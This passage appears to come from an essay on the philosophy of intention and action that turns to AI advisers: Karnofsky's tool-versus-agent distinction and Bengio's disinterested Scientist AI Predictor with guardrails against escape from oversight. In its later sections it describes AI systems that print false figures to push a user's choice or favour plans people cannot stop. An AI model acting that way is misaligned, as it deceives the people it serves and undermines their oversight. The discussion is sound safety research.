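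If these definitions are right, persistence alone doesn't distinguish an executor from an adviser. The consultant may be more persistent about the trip to Lyon than the traveller is, but she isn't committed to boarding the train herself.

*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a working dialogue system that shows the same split. The system's planning follows the 1990 principles, including the conditions for giving up an intention. It infers what a user is trying to do and adopts the user's goals as its own unless they conflict with its other goals and obligations. In the sample dialogue, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user wants a vaccination, gives the route to a pharmacy, asks the pharmacy whether it has vaccine, and asks for the user's age. When the user asks why, Eva explains that it needs to check eligibility, then asks for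 the age again because it still has the goal of finding out. Later it offers to make an appointment, and makes one when the user agrees.

Eva advises on the route and makes the booking for the same goal. Under the definitions, it can have the persistent goal that the user gets vaccinated, but it can intend only its own questions, answers and bookings. The dialogue is the developers' own sample, so it illustrates how the program should work and isn't an independent test.

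### Objections to the definition

Munindar Singh made the best-known criticisms of the theory, which Creel sets out and tries to repair. One concerns Cohen and Levesque's theorem about persistent goals. Suppose someone has a persistent goal that p, is never wrong when he believes that p, and won't come to believe p impossible before he drops the goal. Then p eventually comes true. To prove this, they assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, so he will drop it at some point. By the definition of a persistent goal, he must first believe either that p is true or that it is impossible. We've supposed he won't believe it impossible, so he must come to believe it true, and since he isn't wrong about that, p is true.

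In Singh's example, p is the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Someone can easily meet the theorem's conditions without telling Kohl or doing anything about it, yet the theorem implies that Kohl will end up on the summit. Singh blames the assumption about dropping goals, which lets people put things off, and the lack of any principle that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. The example also shows that someone can have a persistent goal for years without acting on it.

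Repeated actions cause another problem. A persistent goal has to be for something the agent believes isn't yet the case. Suppose the traveller deliberately phones the railway and finds the line engaged. He has done what he intended, so by the definition he can't now intend to phone again. Creel adds the expected outcome to the intention, so the traveller can intend to phone *and get through*. That seems a sensible repair, and it matches how people would normally describe his intention.

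Singh also showed that the definition doesn't allow an agent to have several intentions at once if it isn't sure which of them it will finish first. For example, the traveller can't intend both to book a berth and to pack, in whichever order turns out to be convenient. Creel concludes that there should be a weaker kind of intention for agents who haven't yet settled on a precise plan. This would bring the theory closer to Bratman's partial plans.

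The objections don't refute the central idea of persistence, but they raise the question of what sort of thing it is. Most of the definition of a persistent goal describes the agent's current beliefs and goals, but the last clause describes what will happen to the goal in future. Creel observes that an agent needn't be aware of this clause and can be mistaken about its own commitments. A program could therefore satisfy the definition without storing any item that means "keep this goal", as long as nothing in it deletes the goal too early. Cohen and Levesque offered their theory as a specification for designers, who can meet it however they like.

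### Believing that a plan is good and adopting it

The philosopher John Pollock arrived at the idea of adoption differently, while designing OSCAR, a program that finds plans by reasoning instead of by a fixed search procedure. In *Planning Agents*, he distinguishes epistemic cognition, which is thinking about what to believe, from thinking about what to do. OSCAR does most of its planning with epistemic cognition. Given a goal, it looks for an action that would achieve the goal under some condition, then for a plan that would bring about that condition, and so on until it reaches a condition that is already true. It ends with a conclusion of the form "this is a plan for that goal".

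Such a conclusion is a belief, which an adviser could also hold. Pollock allows that, for a planner this simple, drawing the conclusion can perhaps count as adopting the plan.

He thinks that once plans have expected values and compete, adopting a plan differs from believing it to be a plan for a goal. The conclusion is then that something is a plan for a goal and has a certain expected value, and many such conclusions can be true of plans that can't all be carried out. The traveller correctly believes that the dinner is worth 40, and he still believes it when he declines. If adopting a plan were the same as believing it to be a plan with such a value, he would have to adopt the dinner as well as the train, or stop believing something true. The coin toss is another example, since it changed which journey the traveller had adopted but left his estimate of both at 65.

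Pollock infers that an agent needs machinery beyond its reasoning about plans to decide which of them to adopt. The agent can form beliefs about what each plan is worth and which plans compete, but it still has "non-epistemic decisions" to make. Pollock also warns that it can't simply pick the plan with the higher expected value. The dinner illustrates one reason, since at 40 it loses to the night train on its own but wins together with the flight.

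Believing that he should adopt certain plans is not enough for the traveller to adopt them, even if the belief takes account of how the plans compete. He might compare whole sets of plans and conclude that he should adopt the flight and the dinner. But the consultant can reach the same conclusion about him without adopting anything, and the traveller can reach it himself and still not adopt the plans, just as he can lie in bed thinking that it would be better to get up.

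A designer could write a program in which drawing this conclusion automatically adds the plan to the store of adopted ones, with no separate act of will. Unlike an ordinary belief about plans, the conclusion would still constrain later planning. So Pollock has a strong case that adopting a plan isn't the same as believing that it has a certain value. His case that adoption needs a decision of a different kind is weaker, since it depends on what else a belief is allowed to do in the system.

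Real agents need to store adopted plans because new goals keep arriving before they have finished with the old ones. An agent that carried out each winning plan immediately might not need to. Pollock points out that people plan for a new goal separately and then try to merge the result with their existing plans, rather than discarding those plans and starting again with one enormous goal. In his example, Horatio is at the library and wants to know both Beethoven's birthday and the time. He can ask the librarian and walk to a clock, but the walk takes him out of the library, so OSCAR adds the constraint that he must ask first.

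No agent could check for every possible interference of this kind before acting, so Pollock has the agent assume that its separate plans are compatible and keep checking for conflicts at low priority while carrying them out. This differs somewhat from the 1988 design, in which options pass through a filter before the agent weighs them. But that filter can be rough, and in both designs new plans must adjust to fit those already adopted.

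### Refining a plan while carrying it out

Pollock also agrees with Bratman that plans should start out vague. One reason is that the planner may not yet know the details. Someone can plan to fly to Los Angeles before knowing anything about flight times, and refine the plan when the timetable becomes available. A plan that makes no unnecessary commitments about timing, order or method is also less likely to conflict with whatever comes up next. If the traveller decides only to pack before nine, he can take a long phone call at six without revising the plan.

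Plans usually stay vague well into the action. Pollock plans to get a coffee by walking to the kitchen door, then to the espresso machine, and making a cup. He doesn't plan where to put his feet, and he may choose whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first based on where he is standing, or on a whim. He may plan to do something this afternoon, but he rarely plans an exact time such as 3:07:13.

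To carry out a step, though, an agent has to decide exactly how and when to do it. Pollock doubts that this requires a precise schedule. He decides to do one thing now, and when he has done it, he decides to do something else now. The traveller's plan includes leaving for the station at about nine. By nine he has booked his berth and packed his bag, but he still has to get up and leave.

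## The view that a further state must start the action

At nine the traveller's bag is by the door, but he is still in his chair. He hasn't changed his mind or found a flaw in the plan, and a minute later he stands up and puts on his coat. Nanay's *Motor Imagery and Action Execution* describes the same gap between intending and acting. Someone working at a computer wants a sip of the tea beside it, believes the tea isn't too hot and intends to drink some, but doesn't. Then she suddenly finds herself drinking. Nanay asks which mental state she has at that moment that she didn't have a second before, and considers this the fundamental question in the philosophy of action.

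The novelist Robert Musil, whom Nanay quotes, wrote in his diary that he had never caught himself in the act of willing. He would lie in bed, think that he ought to turn over, and notice with some dismay that he hadn't. Then, in an unguarded moment, he would turn over, and the first thing he was conscious of was the movement.

Many philosophers think that acting on a plan requires both an intention formed in advance and a further state that starts the movement. They disagree about whether this further state is a second intention or something closer to motor control, and some doubt that every action needs one.

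### A second intention

In 1983 John Searle distinguished a prior intention, which the traveller forms in the afternoon, from an intention in action, which he has while he is leaving. Searle held that the intention in action is part of the action and more specific than the prior intention. Someone's prior intention may be just to raise his arm, while his intention in action also covers how the arm rises and how fast. Myles Brand drew a similar line between prospective and immediate intentions, and Bratman drew one between future-directed and present-directed intentions. The terms "distal" and "proximal" come from Alfred Mele's 1992 work.

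On Mele's account, a proximal intention takes over the content of the distal one. When the time comes, it activates whatever in the brain's motor system produces bodily movements, and it sustains the action to completion. The intention doesn't have to be detailed. In one of his examples, a woman at a bus stop sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running to save him before she has worked out how.

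Brozzo (2021) argues in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* that the second intention is superfluous. Suppose someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes and keeps track of the time. After ten minutes, she will intend to raise it *now*. Brozzo thinks this is the same intention, which the person would express in different words, and that realising the time has come gives it the force to start the action. Brozzo compares it to a desire to keep a three o'clock appointment. The desire begins to motivate the person at three, and nobody supposes it needs help from a special "executive desire".

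The early intention also continues after the action begins. If someone decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday, she has to keep intending it all the way across, or she will give up and climb into her friends' boat. Since the early intention can keep her swimming, Brozzo sees no need for another kind of intention.

This is a good argument against having two kinds of intention, but it still leaves a gap between intending and acting. At one minute past nine, the traveller knows the time and intends to leave at nine, but he is still sitting down. Brozzo leaves open exactly how an intention that has acquired this force activates the motor system. Mele could reply that the traveller hasn't yet formed a proximal intention. But then we need to explain why he forms it a minute later, and we can still ask whether he could have a proximal intention and not get up.

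### "I" and "now"

Brozzo's arm-raiser had to realise that the ten minutes were over. In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), John Perry argued that realisations like this are indispensable to explaining action. Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "here", which pick out different things depending on who uses them, when and where. In one of Perry's examples, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and believes all along, correctly, that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting is starting *now*.

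Perry's other famous example concerns "I". He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. He stopped when he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but that belief didn't lead him to check his own trolley.

The consultant's itinerary for the traveller's journey home from Lyon includes the entry "board at 20:30". The entry is the same whatever the time is and whoever is reading it. To act on it, the traveller has to recognise that it is 20:30 now and that he is the one who should board. If his watch is slow, he will stay on the bench even though he accepts everything in the itinerary. The consultant may see that it is 20:30 and stay where she is, because it isn't her train. Adding the date, the platform and the traveller's full name to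 the entry would not help, because he could accept all of that and still not realise that the time had come.

So a plan needs a link to "I" and "now" before it can lead anyone to act, but the link may be only a belief. "It is half past eight now" is an ordinary belief about the time, and Sinhababu's account of intention already includes such a condition, since the desire and belief lead the person to act once he believes the right situation has arisen. The link doesn't have to be explicit either. A program can compare a stored time with the computer's clock and send a command at the right moment without storing anything that means "now".

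Brozzo disagrees with philosophers who think that acting also requires indexicals for the things acted on, such as "that rock". A woman who decides to go grocery shopping can act on that intention by getting up and leaving the house before she has chosen a route or even a shop. This is a convincing counterexample for objects, but it doesn't affect Perry's point about "now", and Brozzo's own account relies on the agent keeping track of the time.

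### Three levels of intention

Elisabeth Pacherie has proposed a three-level model that keeps distal and proximal intentions and adds motor intentions below them. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revised the model in *Intentions*.

| Level | What it represents | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | The goal and the plan, in concepts, often with little detail about the situation | Whether the action still serves the agent's reasons and fits her other plans |
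| Proximal | The planned action, tied to the present moment and to what the agent perceives | Whether the action is on course in the situation as she perceives it |
| Motor | The immediate goal and the movements for reaching it, in a form the motor system can use | The precision and smoothness of the movement, mostly automatically and on a very fine timescale |

In Pacherie's model, all three levels of intention stay active throughout the action, whereas in the two-stage theories the distal intention often has no further role once a proximal one exists. If the client phones to cancel as the traveller is leaving, he has to give up his distal intention. If his bag blocks the door, he goes round it, which is an adjustment at the proximal level. If the door handle is stiff, his grip tightens at the motor level before he has thought about it.

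The motor level helps with an old problem about what makes a movement an action. A man intends to kneel to propose marriage, but when he sees his beloved, he is so overcome with emotion that he feels weak and sinks to the floor. His intention caused him to end up on his knees, yet he didn't kneel. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say this is because the causal chain bypassed any motor intention. An intention can therefore produce exactly the intended movement without the agent acting on it, so whether a movement is an action also depends on how the plan leads to it.

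Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that the motor level doesn't contain intentions. They accept that motor representations can represent outcomes as well as muscle contractions. For instance, there is evidence that some markers of motor processing stay the same whether someone grasps an object with ordinary pliers, which grip when the hand closes, or reverse pliers, which grip when it opens. But a motor representation has a different format from an intention, much as a line on a map differs from written directions for the same route. A traveller can reason from his intention to catch a train to a conclusion about when to leave, but he can't use a motor representation of grasping a handle as a premise.

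The interface problem, as Butterfill and Sinigaglia call it, is to explain why an intention and a motor representation that both direct an action normally direct it to the same outcome, if no single process of reasoning can combine them. They suggest that an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to the motor representation of it, roughly as someone might say "do *that*" while pointing.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede that "motor intention" departs somewhat from traditional usage. They keep the term because people also form motor representations when they imagine acting or watch someone else act, whereas a motor intention has the function of bringing about what it represents. The consultant could have a motor representation of grasping a handle while watching the traveller open the door, but she lacks a state with that content whose function is to move her own hand.

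### Motor imagery as the trigger

Nanay himself proposes that motor imagery starts the tea-drinking. The familiar example is closing one's eyes and imagining reaching for an apple, but he uses the term more broadly. Before someone moves, a series of brain areas becomes active, ending with the primary motor cortex. He defines motor imagery as activity late in this process that doesn't lead to movement, so it can be involuntary and unconscious.

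Nanay's evidence comes partly from spinal reflexes. The reflexes produced by tapping a tendon weaken while people prepare a movement and strengthen again shortly before it begins. Imagining a movement also strengthens them. Nanay infers that this increase in excitability is necessary for movement but not sufficient, since people who only imagine moving stay still. Other studies suggest that imagining a movement makes it more likely to occur, and that imagining a different one interferes with it. He notes that the first finding seems so far to cover only some simple bodily movements.

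On this view, desires and intentions motivate an action such as drinking, and motor imagery helps to trigger it. Davidson and Mele gave both roles to the same states. Nanay separates them because motor imagery isn't a reason for doing anything, and people aren't normally aware of it. He thinks motor imagery also helps to explain weakness of will. When someone who means to finish a grant proposal sees the television remote, it evokes imagery of picking it up and pressing the button, which makes her more likely to do so, and Nanay therefore advises hiding the remote.

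Nanay also applies the idea to a 2011 addiction study by Wiers and colleagues. Alcoholics practised pushing a joystick away when they saw pictures of alcohol and pulling it towards them when they saw other drinks. A year later, they had made significantly more progress in recovery than people who had no training or training unrelated to alcohol. In Nanay's view, pictures of alcohol now evoked imagery that conflicted with reaching for a drink. Wiers and colleagues tentatively suggested that the training had changed emotions instead. The result fits Nanay's account but doesn't test it against theirs.

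Nanay claims only that motor imagery makes an action more likely. A diver can stand at the edge of a pool and imagine the dive ten times without diving, so something else must explain why she dives the eleventh time. His proposal therefore only partly answers his own question about the tea. But it does make it plausible that what starts an action need not be a reason for doing it.

### Plans that specify a cue

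Pacherie doubts that an intention has to trigger an action to be one of its causes. She draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When an alarm clock rings at five, its reaching five is the triggering cause. Setting the alarm the night before is the structuring cause, because it made the clock ring when it reached five. The traveller's decision could have worked the same way, by preparing him so that seeing the clock or hearing a taxi would get him out of his chair. He would then need no further intention at nine.

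Psychologists have studied plans that are meant to do this. A *goal intention* has the form "I intend to reach Z". An *implementation intention* has the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X". The traveller's might be "if the church clock strikes nine, I will put on my coat". Peter Gollwitzer, who introduced the distinction, thinks that with an implementation intention, control of the action passes to the cue, so that encountering the cue triggers the action automatically.

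Goal intentions alone are fairly unreliable. Paschal Sheeran estimated in 2002 that people act on their good intentions 53% of the time. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 independent tests of whether adding an if-then plan helps, with more than 8,000 participants in total. On average, people with if-then plans did 0.65 standard deviations better than people without them (d = 0.65). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one.

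Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) combined 642 tests in *The when and how of planning*. The effects of planning ranged from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was thinking, feeling or behaviour. They were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then format, when people were highly motivated to pursue the goal and when they rehearsed the plan.

The comparison with plain goal intentions is good evidence that being settled on a goal often isn't enough, and that a link to a concrete situation helps. The larger effect of the if-then format also suggests that the link itself matters, rather than just the extra detail, though those tests may have differed in other ways. But these experiments compared what people achieved and didn't identify the state that started each action. Mele's and Pacherie's views would both predict that the plan helps. A defender of Mele could say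 that hearing the clock makes the traveller form a proximal intention to get up, while Pacherie could say that the clock gets him up directly because of how he prepared.

People often act on a goal without an if-then plan, so acting can't require one. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that the plan's cue may never occur, or may trigger the action when something the agent hasn't noticed makes it a bad idea. Deciding late is more flexible, but the agent may be unprepared when the time comes.

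### Brain activity before a movement

In experiments published in the 1980s, Benjamin Libet tried to find out when people decide to move. Participants flexed a wrist whenever they liked while watching a dot move round a clock face, and reported where the dot was when they felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. On average, participants placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but a gradual build-up of brain activity known as the readiness potential had started about 550 milliseconds before the muscle did. Libet concluded that the brain had begun the action at least 350 milliseconds before participants were aware of intending it, so their conscious intentions had not initiated it.

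One problem is how he measured the readiness potential. It is too faint to see in a single trial, so researchers average many recordings, aligned to the start of the movement. This method would miss any similar build-up that no movement followed, so the averages don't show how reliably a readiness potential leads to a movement.

Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. Movement-related brain activity constantly fluctuates at random, and a movement begins when the activity crosses a threshold. A participant who has agreed to move at some point, for no particular reason, keeps the activity fairly close to the threshold and in effect waits for a fluctuation to carry it over. Averaging the recordings backwards from each movement will then always show a build-up, because the average includes only fluctuations that crossed the threshold.

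To test this, Schurger and colleagues interrupted participants with a signal to respond at once. If people had been steadily building up to a movement during each trial, their fastest responses should have come late in the trial, whereas if the activity was only fluctuating, fast and slow responses should have been spread evenly over it. They found an even spread. This casts serious doubt on Libet's claim that the decision happens when the readiness potential starts. The decision may instead happen when the activity crosses the threshold, which comes much later and could coincide with the conscious urge.

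Libet's timing wouldn't rule out proximal intentions in any case, because Mele allows that some of them are not conscious. Schurger's model poses more of a challenge to the idea that a distinct state initiates the action. If it is right, the participant intends from the start to follow the instructions, and the difference between the moment of moving and the second before could be a chance fluctuation. Something similar could be true of the tea. But Schurger and colleagues regard the threshold crossing as one of many factors in the movement rather than *the* cause of it. Their task also removed any reason for moving at one moment rather than another, whereas the traveller has a reason to act in time to catch a train.

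### Whether every action needs a proximal intention

Some philosophers deny that every intentional action involves a proximal intention. Ann Bumpus connects intentions with planning and with reasoning about means. Since many spontaneous actions involve neither, she concludes that people perform them without any relevant intention. George Botterill doubts that everyday psychology has any clear place for proximal intentions. Marcela Herdova argues that participants in experiments like Libet's don't have them, because the states that supposedly fill the role share too few functions with clear examples of proximal intentions.

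Mele thinks these critics set the bar for intentions too high. In *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) tested whether ordinary speakers agree with the critics. They gave 197 American participants short stories about simple actions and asked them to rate their agreement with statements about those actions from 1 to 7. In one story, Carlos takes part in a brain experiment and presses whichever of two buttons he feels like pressing. The average rating was 6.27 for the statement that he intended to press the orange button when he pressed it, 6.28 for the statement that he pressed it intentionally, and 2.08 for the statement that he intended to produce the brain wave that resulted.

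A second study used the more pointed wording that the person "had an intention to do that right then". The average rating was 5.84 for Carlos and 5.76 for a driver who slams on her brakes when a dog runs into the road. On average, participants did not judge in any story that someone had acted intentionally without intending to, or had intended to act without acting intentionally.

The surveys are a problem for Botterill's claim about everyday psychology, and they suggest that Bumpus uses "intention" more narrowly than most people do. They can't show what happens in the driver's head before she brakes, and Mele and colleagues don't claim that they do. Mele holds that it is partly a question for neuroscience whether a proximal intention plays a role in every intentional action. Participants also answered questions about a series of similar stories, so they may have noticed a pattern and followed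 it.

Herdova (2024) replies in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed* that intentions have many functions besides triggering actions, and that other states can trigger at least some intentional actions. If so, whatever set off the driver's braking need not have been an intention. Part of this disagreement is about the word "intention", since both sides can accept that something started the movement but differ over whether it had enough of an intention's other features to be called one.

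The philosopher Yair Levy goes further in *Disjunctivism about Intending* and denies that intending is a mental state. On his view, someone who acts with the intention of catching a train is either catching it intentionally or making some kind of failed attempt to catch it, and the two cases share no inner state of intention. He models this on a view of perception on which seeing a cup and hallucinating one share no mental state at their core, even if the person can't tell them apart.

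One of Levy's arguments concerns a person who grabs a ball that suddenly flies past. Bratman had suggested that she may be carrying out a general policy of protecting herself from flying objects. Levy answers that there must have been a first time, before she had any such policy. He also denies that she is following a plan-like intention, because if reaching out doesn't work, she typically won't look for another way to catch the ball. He accepts that her brain tracks the ball's position and the speed of her hand, but he puts this below the level at which people have intentions. Pacherie would presumably call some of it a motor intention.

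The example works best against the claim that *every* intentional action involves a plan-like state. The traveller does look for another way when the first one fails, as he did when the railway cancelled his train. Levy says his view also covers intentions for the future. Even if it does, a designer who accepts it still has to build something that moves a system from holding a plan at 20:29 to carrying it out at 20:30.

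## The view that an adviser needs none of these states

The consultant can do her work without intending to board a train, though she does intend to print an itinerary and may care whether her client arrives. Some AI researchers think a machine could give advice as good as hers, or much better, without having its own goals or plans, or anything that starts an action. They also think such a machine would be safer than one that acts.

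### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the best-known version of the contrast between a tool and an agent in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including what the action is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would also score well.

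Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores possible routes and displays the results, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to what it does, but one can do that with any set of actions.

Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from an "oracle". Other writers had imagined an oracle as an AI with its own goals, locked in a box and made to answer questions. In another version, the oracle's goal is to answer questions helpfully, and the consultant is a little like that. Karnofsky's tool has no motivations, so it lacks even the goal of giving advice.

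The word "maximise" is ambiguous here, though, because it could apply to the program's printout or to the traveller's itinerary. The night train and the early flight are each worth 65 to the traveller if he takes them, and staying at home is worth nothing. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that he will go if the program prints the true figures for the flight, so printing them is worth 0.8 × 65 = 52. If the program exaggerates the flight's reliability, he will certainly go, so printing the false figure is worth 65. A program that chose its printout to maximise P would therefore print the false figure, while one that worked out which itinerary would maximise P if he followed it, and then reported the result, would print the true one.

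Stuart Armstrong's criticism in *Tools versus agents* applies mainly to the first kind of program. He argues that a superintelligent tool would favour plans that people find too seductive to refuse or stop, because a plan that people abandon achieves nothing. One reader replied that a tool only has to report correctly which plans would maximise P, and isn't trying to maximise P through its output. That seems to be what Karnofsky meant, but his definition doesn't explain how to build such a program, or how to tell that a very capable one hasn't turned into the first kind.

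### The Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build such an adviser comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" that generates theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate the probability of different answers to a question. It has no persistent goals and can only compute probabilities.

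Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain the idea through three "pillars" of agency, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and favouring behaviour that leads to it.
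- *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with little of the other two pillars of agency. According to the 2025 proposal, removing any one pillar would eliminate agency, but the design limits two as a precaution. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one substantially reduces the risk.

Their notion of goal-directedness is much broader than having adopted a goal, since it would include the traveller's mere desire to sleep. So a system with no preferences about the world lacks something the consultant has, even if she has no commitments about the trip. Bratman would presumably agree that something with no preferences has no intentions either.

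The design has two main components. A generator proposes hypotheses and lines of argument, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator checks them.

### Training the predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the theory of the estimator, which they call the Predictor. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote for their own purposes, and developers then often reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can produce goals that nobody specified, so they want to change the data and the training signal.

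The first step is to rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. If a passenger writes "the night train is always late", the rewritten record states that this passenger wrote those words on a certain date and website. That is true whether or not the train is late. Only direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements go in as facts. A sentence such as "I must get to Lyon at any cost" becomes evidence about the person who wrote it, and the Predictor's task is to explain the sentence instead of continuing it as its writer might.

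Explaining the passenger's complaint that "the night train is always late" means considering whether it is true. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and when the record is a claim, those statements must include the claim itself. The Predictor then assigns the claim a probability. If the train is often late, that one fact would explain complaints by many people who have never met, so Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to be the main explanations.

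The target of the training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement y is true given some circumstances x and all the data:

```
Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)
```

Here P₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data arrive and might favour simpler theories. Dₙ is the fixed set of n records. The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from this posterior, and is zero only when they match it exactly.

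The training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, so engineers can't pick the version whose forecasts turned out best after release. They can later record those effects and add the records to a larger dataset for a new Predictor. The current Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

All this is an untested specification. Bengio and colleagues list what rewriting the data has to achieve but don't provide a finished procedure, and they argue only informally that the Predictor would interpret plain factual questions as people intend them.

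### Asking about the itinerary

Suppose the traveller asks which itinerary will get him to the meeting on time. The surrounding code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, can turn this into two questions for the Predictor. In both, y is "he is at the client's office by 9:00". In the first, x is "he takes the night train", and in the second, x is "he takes the early flight".

The Explainer might suggest that engineering works matter for the train and fog for the flight. With invented figures, the calculation could go like this:

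- There is a 0.2 chance of engineering works. He arrives on time with probability 0.75 if there are works and 1 if there aren't, so the train gets 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.95.
- There is a 0.3 chance of fog. He arrives on time with probability 0.5 in fog and 1 otherwise, so the flight gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85.

The answer to his question is the night train. If he wants to know which journey is *better*, somebody has to factor in what the meeting is worth to him and what each journey costs. The Predictor can treat these as facts about the traveller, or the Scaffold can do the calculation. Either way, the Predictor doesn't have to value his attendance. Like Pollock's belief that something is a plan for a goal, "0.95 for the night train" is a conclusion about the world that anyone can accept without making the journey.

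The Predictor is also stateless, meaning it keeps no memory from one question to the next. It can't stay settled on the night train between three o'clock and eight, although the Scaffold can include a record of earlier questions in x.

Giving the traveller a probability may change it. If he reads 0.95, he may relax and leave home late, so that his real chance falls to 0.89. If he reads 0.92, he might leave a little earlier and have a chance of 0.92. Bengio and colleagues ask for a number that is still correct once he has read it. The Predictor gets questions of the form "if the released answer were q, how probable would y be?", and the Scaffold searches for a q that matches the Predictor's answer.

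Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose the traveller can't decide whether to go and asks how likely he is to go. If he reads 0.9, he may be encouraged and go with probability 0.9, and if he reads 0.1, he may be discouraged and go with probability 0.1. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, and whoever chooses the number also affects whether he travels. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this choice arises in the Scaffold, not the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to make it by explicit rules that people can audit. So the Predictor may have no preference about the trip, but the complete advice system sometimes needs a rule for choosing between forecasts that lead to different outcomes.

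### What "disinterested" means

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested because it has no preference about which outcomes its predictions bring about. They formalize this by considering what happens when possible futures are swapped.

Suppose the railway will draw lots tomorrow to decide whether the train leaves from platform A or platform B, and nothing known today favours either. Now swap A and B in every possible future, together with everything that follows from the draw, and leave the past as it is. Each new future is exactly as probable under the prior as the one it replaced. Call any rearrangement of this kind σ. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such σ,

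```
Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)
```

If the predictor gives a probability of 0.3 that the kiosk on platform A will be crowded when the train leaves from A, it must also give 0.3 that the kiosk on platform B will be crowded when the train leaves from B. A predictor that shaded its answers to get passengers onto platform A would break this rule.

The Bayesian posterior always satisfies it. Pₙ(y | x) is the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. The rearrangement changes neither the prior nor the data, which lie in the past, so the ratio stays the same.

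A real predictor will make mistakes, and some may happen to favour platform A. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the training process, not of every predictor it produces. The process must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. If it gave a predictor extra credit *because* its forecasts sent people to A, it would favour that predictor over its counterpart and break the requirement.

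Platforms A and B are an easy case because they are interchangeable. Arriving in Lyon and missing the meeting can't simply be swapped, because the past makes one of them more probable. Bengio and colleagues reply that the random events beneath such outcomes are equally probable at the finest level of detail, and that a reward for bringing about one outcome would be detectable at that level. They don't claim to have proved this formally.

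They also give an example that shows the limits of the protection. A point moves left or right along a number line at random, and the released forecasts influence which way it goes. If an invariant predictor pulls the point towards +5 from one side, it must pull equally hard towards −5 from the other, so it can't bring the point to +5 from every starting position. But it could steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the property allows some kinds of steering. It also doesn't make a predictor accurate, because a predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is disinterested too.

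### What the theorem proves

Even if the ideal Predictor is harmless, training might produce a harmful one before reaching that ideal. The main theorem gives an upper limit on how likely this is. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail in the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of that event compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor is *dangerous* if it would still raise the odds by more than an agreed amount with the guardrail in place, typically because it repeatedly underestimates the harm.

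In simplified notation, the theorem says that at every step of training

```
probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how badly they score on the training objective. Some fraction of each group is dangerous when training begins from random settings, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short because a limit that holds in every group also holds for the average over the groups.

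The difficult part is showing that R is tiny and C isn't huge. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this calculation only to illustrate scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

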